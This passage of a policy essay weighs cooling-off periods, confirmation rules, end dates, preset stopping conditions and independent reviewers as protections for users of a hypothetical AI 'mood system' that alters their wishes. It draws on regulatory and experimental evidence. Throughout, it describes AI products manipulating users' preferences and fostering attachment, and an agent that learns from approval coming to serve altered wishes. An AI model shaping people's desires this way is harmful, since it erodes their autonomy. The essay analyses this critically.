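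Someone's later approval of a change is evidence that the change was good to the extent that the approval depends on whether it was good. Suppose 90 per cent of the patients a treatment helps say they are glad they had it, and 20 per cent of those it doesn't help say the same. Learning that a patient is glad then multiplies the odds that it helped her by 4.5. Now suppose the mood system makes 99 per cent of its users glad, whether or not their lives have improved. Learning that a user is glad then leaves the odds unchanged. These percentages are invented, but the principle applies to any product. Later approval from a patient or student is usually some evidence that the change was good, because treatment and teaching often fail to produce approval.

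Patients and students can also rely on other evidence. A doctor can ask whether the patient is sleeping and has gone back to work, and an examiner who never met the teacher can mark the student's paper. Most patients asked for the change, so their earlier and later selves agree about it. The model by Carroll and colleagues can represent such wishes about one's own wishes only indirectly, a limitation they acknowledge. A good therapist also works toward ending the therapy, whereas the mood system makes its users want to keep using it.

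A severely depressed patient may refuse treatment she will later be grateful for, and few seven-year-olds would choose school. Other people override their wishes, but they rely on clinical trials and on the judgment of courts, parents and inspectors, whom the treatment or schooling has not changed. They do not rely on a right to withdraw within 14 days, which European law doesn't give patients anyway. Education and medicine show that changing someone's wishes can be legitimate, but they don't support the idea that a withdrawal period makes it legitimate.

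### Where the consumer model applies

| Assumption | Adviser | Companion | Mood system |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outside influence fades | Information lasts, but the user can check it | The appeal fades and attachment may grow | No |
| The product did not set the user's standards | Yes, unless it flatters her | Partly | No |
| Exit restores roughly the earlier position | Mostly | Partly, sometimes with grief | Only if the change is reversible and she agrees to reverse it |

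The consumer model suits an AI adviser that informs its user. She has the same difficulties as anyone who buys a service she can't easily evaluate, and a refund within 14 days is a reasonable protection against them. The model no longer fits when a product sold as an adviser works mainly by making her feel understood.

The right to withdraw gives users of an AI companion real but uneven protection. Many users seem able to tire of a companion, and easy cancellation helps those who do. It helps least the minority who want the companion more while enjoying it less, and it is likely to help them less the longer they use it. Since nobody can identify these people when they sign up, a provider can't truthfully tell a new user that she is safe because she can always leave.

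The cooling-off model does not cover the mood system, because only people on whom the system had not worked would use a right to withdraw. Protecting the others would take a safeguard that doesn't depend on their wanting to leave.

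## Rules that do not rely on the changed person choosing to leave

Several arrangements could protect the user of the mood system without relying on her to leave. She could be required to wait before the system is switched on, or the purchase could lapse unless she confirms it later. The service could end on a fixed date. She could also set conditions in advance under which it must stop, or leave the decision to another person or to a software agent that follows her earlier instructions. Most of these arrangements already exist for products that have little to do with AI.

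### Waiting before the start

Since October 2023, Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), has forbidden firms to show someone buying cryptocurrency from them for the first time an offer he can act on until at least 24 hours after he asks to see it. The firm must then let him continue or leave, and make both options equally prominent. The FCA calls this delay a cooling-off period, but he hasn't bought anything yet, so he has nothing to withdraw from, and if he does nothing, he owns no crypto. An FCA director defended the rules by saying that many people regret a hasty decision, according to Blockworks' *UK Regulator’s New Crypto Rules Include ‘Cooling-off Period’ for Investors*.

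The FCA's *Assessing firms’ compliance with ‘back end’ cryptoasset financial promotions rules* (2024) reports that all the firms in its sample had built in the 24-hour wait. But several offered no clear way to leave at the end, or made that option less prominent than continuing, and some gave customers little or no explanation of why they had to wait. Some also let customers deposit money during the wait without first explaining the fee for withdrawing it, which applied even if they had not bought anything.

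That review checked only compliance. The FCA does not appear to have published how many people drop out during the 24 hours, or whether those who do are better off. The FCA's *Expanding Consumer Access to Investments* (2025) calls such rules "positive frictions". It suggests that some products may need more of them, because about 80 per cent of customers lose money on contracts for difference, which are bets on price movements. The crypto industry group GDF (2026) replied that adding more friction for regulated firms may add complexity without a matching benefit. Figures on who drops out would test both claims.

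Australia has a longer wait for add-on insurance, such as an extended warranty offered with a new phone. The seller must wait at least four days before selling it. Watkins, Breckenridge and colleagues (2021), in *Slowing down to add it up*, tested the leaflet that buyers were to receive at the start of the wait, which told them that the insurance was not compulsory and that they could shop around. In the experiment, 6,243 adults went through an imaginary purchase of a phone, a flight or a loan. Of those who saw no leaflet, 38 per cent added the insurance, compared with 29 per cent of those who saw one. Nobody had to wait, so the leaflet reduced purchases by about a quarter without any delay. If sales fall in real shops, part of the fall may be due to the leaflet rather than the wait.

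*Paternalism and Deliberation* reports an experiment in which members of the American public set rules for someone else's gamble. A player could open up to 25 boxes containing $20 each, but one of them, chosen at random, wiped out all the winnings. Opening 12 or 13 boxes gives the highest average winnings, about $125. The rule-makers could cap the number of boxes, and they expected players to take less risk if they had a day to think. They may be right, but the study had only four players, one for each version of the game, too few to show how waiting affects risk-taking.

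So the evidence that a wait improves decisions is thin. For the mood system, the main argument for a wait is that the system is still off while the buyer thinks. With the numbers used earlier, a buyer under sales pressure still thinks the system is worth its price after 24 hours, but not after about 33. Britain's one-day wait would be slightly too short for her, but a week would be ample, and she would have no attachment or exit cost to overcome. The Truth in Lending Act gives a home-loan borrower a similar chance to reconsider while the lender holds back the money.

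A waiting period protects a user only before she starts. If the system later changes her wishes in a way the provider didn't describe, the waiting period is already over. She also has to decide without knowing what the altered mood is like, which may be the main thing she would want to know.

### Asking her to confirm

A confirmation rule makes an agreement lapse unless the person later confirms it. Harrison, in *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work*, proposes one for sales in Australian homes. The buyer would have to contact the company between 24 and 48 hours after signing to confirm the sale, and the company would preferably be barred from contacting her in the meantime.

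Paul Harrison, who teaches marketing at Deakin University in Melbourne, had tested the idea with his colleague Josh Newton. The fullest account of their experiment is in WEstjustice's *Knock it off!* (2017), a report on doorstep selling to which several community legal centres contributed. In an online survey, 759 people chose between $2 immediately and $1 plus a chance to win $25. The researchers then randomly divided the 240 who chose the gamble into four groups of 60. The last column of the table is calculated from the experiment's rules and the reported percentages.

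| Group | What the person could do within 48 hours | Result of doing nothing | Number who kept the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing | Gamble | 60 |
| Withdrawal right | Make contact to switch to $2 | Gamble | 60 |
| Confirmation, unprompted | Send an e-mail to keep the gamble | $2 | 0 |
| Confirmation, prompted | Answer an e-mail to keep the gamble | $2 | 18 or 42 |

The published summary, Consumer Action Law Centre's *New research shows cooling off doesn't work* (2016), reports that 100 per cent of both the withdrawal group and the unprompted group "did not change their initial decision". That is true only in the sense that nobody wrote in. As a result, the 60 people in one group kept the gamble they had chosen, while the 60 in the other forfeited it.

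The result for the prompted group is unclear for a different reason. According to the summary, 30 per cent of them switched to the alternative when asked, which suggests they thought the $2 was better. According to WEstjustice, the 30 per cent were the people who confirmed. Harrison writes just that around 30 per cent "only responded when contacted". If 30 per cent confirmed, 18 people kept the gamble and 42 lost it. If 30 per cent switched, the other 42 must all have answered the e-mail to keep the gamble, because anyone who didn't reply would have lost it.

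WEstjustice's version is more plausible, because nobody in the unprompted group sent an e-mail. But it undermines one of Harrison's headline claims, that customers with a withdrawal right don't change their minds even when the alternative is "subjectively better". If the 30 per cent were confirming, nothing in the results shows that anyone preferred the $2, and the other 70 per cent may never have opened the message. The Consumer Action Law Centre, a Melbourne legal and campaigning organisation that commissioned the research, expected the full report in November 2016. WEstjustice was still waiting for it a year later, and it does not appear to have been published.

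The published accounts also do not give the odds of winning the $25. If they were better than one in 25, the gamble was worth more on average than $2, so keeping it may have been sensible. No salesman had talked these people into it. None of the 60 people withdrew, but that is compatible with a true withdrawal rate of up to about 5 per cent, and most of the American figures for contractors and direct sellers fall within that range.

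The experiment showed that the default decided almost everything when a dollar or two was at stake. This is awkward for supporters of both confirmation rules and withdrawal rights. Harrison argues that confirmation works best without any contact from the seller, but in his experiment that version cancelled every choice, including any that people were happy with. WEstjustice concedes that a confirmation rule might stop legitimate trade and suggests a limited trial with solar panels, where buyers have more at stake and presumably more reason to reply.

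In July 2026 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the national regulator, recommended that buyers in all unsolicited sales have to confirm the purchase, separately from the sales conversation, before the seller can take payment. The ACCC's *Misleading and high pressure unsolicited sales practices widespread* reports a survey in which about 40 per cent of people who had bought something this way in the past two years regretted it. Only 63 per cent of the salespeople had told them about the existing right to withdraw within ten business days.

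Consumer groups had wanted a ban on unsolicited selling. In *ACCC releases blistering report on harms but falls short*, Consumer Action Law Centre objects that a confirmation rule depends on salespeople with a record of breaking the law. Energy Consumers Australia also expressed disappointment in its *Statement in response to ACCC unsolicited selling and lead generation report* (2026). The objection is weaker than it sounds because a salesperson who hides the need to confirm loses the sale, while hiding a withdrawal right helps keep it. Salespeople might still coach buyers or send the confirmation themselves.

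The head of the same organisation had complained earlier, in Consumer Action Law Centre's *Cooling off doesn't work*, that sales staff mention the withdrawal right to falsely reassure customers that signing doesn't commit them to anything. Under a confirmation rule, that reassurance would be true. An AI provider makes much the same sales pitch when it tells hesitant users they can always switch the system off, and whether this is true depends on what those users will want by then.

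Requiring confirmation counters inertia but does much less about changed wishes. In the earlier example, with an exit cost of 10, a shift of 20 in the user's wishes was enough to defeat a withdrawal right. Suppose confirming takes 5 worth of trouble. She then keeps the system only if she values it at more than 105, because doing nothing would get her 100 back. From a starting value of 70, that takes a shift of more than 35. The extra margin helps against a product that changes people slightly, but the mood system shifts her wishes by 40, so she confirms, probably on the first day she is allowed to.

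She would be better protected if she had to confirm while the system was still off. The rule would then require a wait followed by a decision, as the British crypto rules do.

### Ending on a fixed date

A service with a fixed end date stops unless the customer buys it again. In the newspaper experiment by Miller and colleagues, readers were more willing to take a trial that ended automatically than one that turned into a subscription. Under the British crypto rules, customers must sign a declaration of what sort of investor they are, which for ordinary customers includes a limit of 10 per cent of their net assets on high-risk investments. According to the FCA, the declaration expires after 12 months, and the firm needs a new one before it can make them further offers.

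Repeated consent of this kind helps people who have lost interest to leave. Einav and colleagues estimate that a choice every six months would remove a little under half of the extra revenue from inertia. But the user of the mood system hasn't lost interest. If she renews it every eight weeks for a year, the same altered wish produces all six or so renewals, so they aren't separate pieces of evidence that it suits her.

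A compulsory break before renewal would make the end date more useful. Suppose the system stops after eight weeks, and the shift of 40 in her wishes then fades with a time of 20 days. On the day it stops, she values another course at 110 and would pay 100 for it. The value falls below 100 after

20 × ln(40 / 30) ≈ 5.8 days

so a break of a week would be enough, and one of four weeks would bring her valuation down to about 80. If the shift is permanent, no break is long enough. The provider would have to find out which is the case by stopping the system for a random sample of users and asking them some weeks later whether they want it back. Even if the effects do fade, some people will go back to the product, as ChatGPT users apparently did after the trial by Zhao and colleagues.

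An end date can also hurt people. Some users grieved when OpenAI removed GPT-4o, and a user whose mood has depended on the system may feel much worse when it stops. Announcing the date at the start should reduce the harm, and gradually reducing the effect might too. If stopping suddenly is dangerous for a user, an automatic end date is the wrong rule unless someone is looking after her when the date arrives.

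### Conditions set in advance

Odysseus wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore whatever he said while the song lasted. Britain's GAMSTOP scheme similarly lets gamblers bar themselves from licensed gambling websites for six months, a year or five years, and they can't lift the bar early. Dutch law lets psychiatric patients agree, while they are well, to compulsory treatment in a later episode under conditions they describe. A very small example is the box on the Australian insurance leaflet that buyers could tick to refuse any further sales approach about the insurance. Between 20 and 24 per cent of the people Watkins and colleagues tested ticked it, depending on whether the leaflet also showed how much of the premiums the insurer paid out in claims. The payout figure confused many people and seems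 to have distracted them from the box.

During the wait, before the mood system has affected her, the user could write down conditions for stopping it. She might require it to stop if she spends more than two hours a day with it or sees much less of her friends. The system would then stop when either condition was met, without her having to do anything and whatever she said at the time.

Choosing the measure is difficult. A condition that the system should stop if she feels worse would be useless, because the system raises her mood whether or not her life is improving. Her answers to questions about satisfaction are unreliable for the same reason. Sleep, days at work and money spent are safer measures because an independent record can confirm them, though a determined user could falsify some of them.

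Even a good measure produces false alarms. Suppose she normally meets friends eight times a month, with the meetings scattered at random, and sets the system to stop if she meets them fewer than four times. An ordinary month would trigger the condition about 4 per cent of the time. Over a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40 per cent. If the system reduced her average to four meetings a month, the condition would be triggered within three months about 82 per cent of the time. She can have fewer false alarms by requiring two bad months in a row, but then a real decline would last longer before the system stopped.

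She also won't foresee everything. She may take a job in another city, where she knows nobody, and lose the system just when it is most useful to her. If she can cancel the condition at will, it won't restrain her once her wishes have changed, but if she can't, she is stuck with a rule that no longer fits her life. A reasonable compromise would pause the system when the condition is met and let her lift the condition only after two weeks without the system.

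### Leaving the decision to someone else

Someone who has never used the system can notice that a user has moved to another city. Before starting, the user could name a doctor, a sister or a paid reviewer, explain what she hopes to get from the system and what would worry her, and give that person the power to end her use of it. She must also specify what happens if that person does nothing, because a reviewer who is too busy to respond can't protect her if the system continues by default.

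Sellers who check their own customers have an incentive to pass them, and British crypto firms are a discouraging example. One category of customer has to hold a certificate from an authorised firm that vouches for their knowledge of investments. The FCA found that some customers had submitted certificates that were obviously jokes, and that firms had not checked them. Firms also have to test whether customers understand the risks. In some tests "all of the above" was the right answer every time it appeared, and in another the right answer was always much longer than the wrong ones.

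An independent reviewer removes that motive only if the reviewer's income doesn't depend on the provider. Paying the reviewer the same fee whether the system stops or continues would help. The user herself may exert more pressure than the provider. A sister who sees her cheerful for the first time in years, and hears her plead to keep the system, will find it hard to refuse.

Reviewers may also be too strict. In *Paternalism and Deliberation*, most rule-makers thought that the average player would open too many boxes. They tended to set the cap above the number they thought right, but they set it no higher for a player who had a day to reflect or who could revise the decision the next day. Some rule-makers could also impose a wait, and they added it without relaxing the cap. If reviewers of AI systems behave the same way, a user who has thought carefully about what she wants will get no more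 freedom than one who hasn't. A game with boxes is very different from a sister's mood, though, and people may be less strict with someone they know.

A software agent wouldn't tire of her pleading or depend on her friendship. It could read her sleep and spending records every day and switch the mood system off according to instructions she gave before she started using it. But as in the model by Carroll and colleagues, an agent that learned from her approval while the system was running would come to serve her altered wishes. Its instructions would therefore have to stay fixed, and it should come from a company with no stake in the mood system. Fixed instructions raise the same problem as the job in another city, so the agent should probably refer doubtful cases to a person.

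### One mood system under five rules

The table assumes that the mood system changes its user's wishes within the first fortnight.

| Rule | Who must act, and when | If nobody acts | How it fails once her wishes have changed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-week wait before the start | The user, on day 7, with the system still off | The system never starts | It has already done its work and offers nothing more | People who need help wait for it |
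| Confirmation on day 14 | The user, with the system running | The service ends and she gets her money back | She confirms eagerly | Contented users lose it by forgetting |
| End after eight weeks, then a four-week break | The user, after the break | The system stays off | She buys it again, unless her old wishes return during the break | It interrupts something that may be working |
| Stopping conditions | The user, before the start; a monitor afterwards | The system runs until a condition is met | She evades the conditions, or the system distorts what they measure | False alarms, and rules that no longer fit her life |
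| Decision by a reviewer or agent at eight weeks | The reviewer or agent, under her earlier instructions | The system stops, if her instructions say so | She or the provider wins the reviewer over, or the agent learns her new wishes | Someone else overrules her |

Confirmation on day 14 and an end date without a break have the same weakness as a withdrawal right, because the changed user still decides. The other rules avoid this by having the decision made before the change, after the change has faded, or by someone who hasn't been through it.

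### The cost of stopping something good

All of these protections can make people worse off. A one-week wait is mildly paternalistic, since everyone may still buy the system afterwards, but it delays careful buyers as much as impulsive ones. A reviewer's veto is much more paternalistic, because an adult may lose something she wants because someone else thinks it is bad for her. A defender of the veto can reply that she chose the reviewer. That reply is fair on the day she makes the choice, but it becomes less convincing the longer she has lived with wishes her earlier self didn't have, so her signed consent doesn't settle whose judgment should count.

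How ready a reviewer should be to stop the system depends on what each mistake would cost. If *H* is the harm of letting a bad intervention continue and *B* is the loss from stopping a good one, the reviewer should stop it when the probability that it is bad exceeds

*B* / (*B* + *H*)

Suppose wrongly continuing would do the user 60 units of harm and wrongly stopping would do her 20. The reviewer should then stop the system if the chance that it is harming her is above 25 per cent. For a severely depressed patient the two figures might be reversed, and the reviewer should then leave the system running unless the chance of harm is above 75 per cent. A fixed end date stops the system regardless of this difference, which is a good reason not to apply one to medical treatment without a doctor's involvement.

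The rules work better together than alone. The user could spend the week's wait writing her conditions and choosing a reviewer. The system would then run for at most eight weeks, stop for four, and restart only if she still wanted it and the reviewer agreed. This is a lot of procedure for a product that costs 100, and nobody would tolerate it for an AI adviser that compares mortgages. It makes sense only for products shown to strengthen people's wish to continue without improving their lives. Trials that measure wanting and liking separately, as Kirk and colleagues did, could identify these products before they go on general sale.

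The break also makes the review fairer to her later self. If she has been off the system for four weeks, has her old wishes back as far as anyone can tell, and still wants to return, a reviewer should have evidence of harm before refusing.
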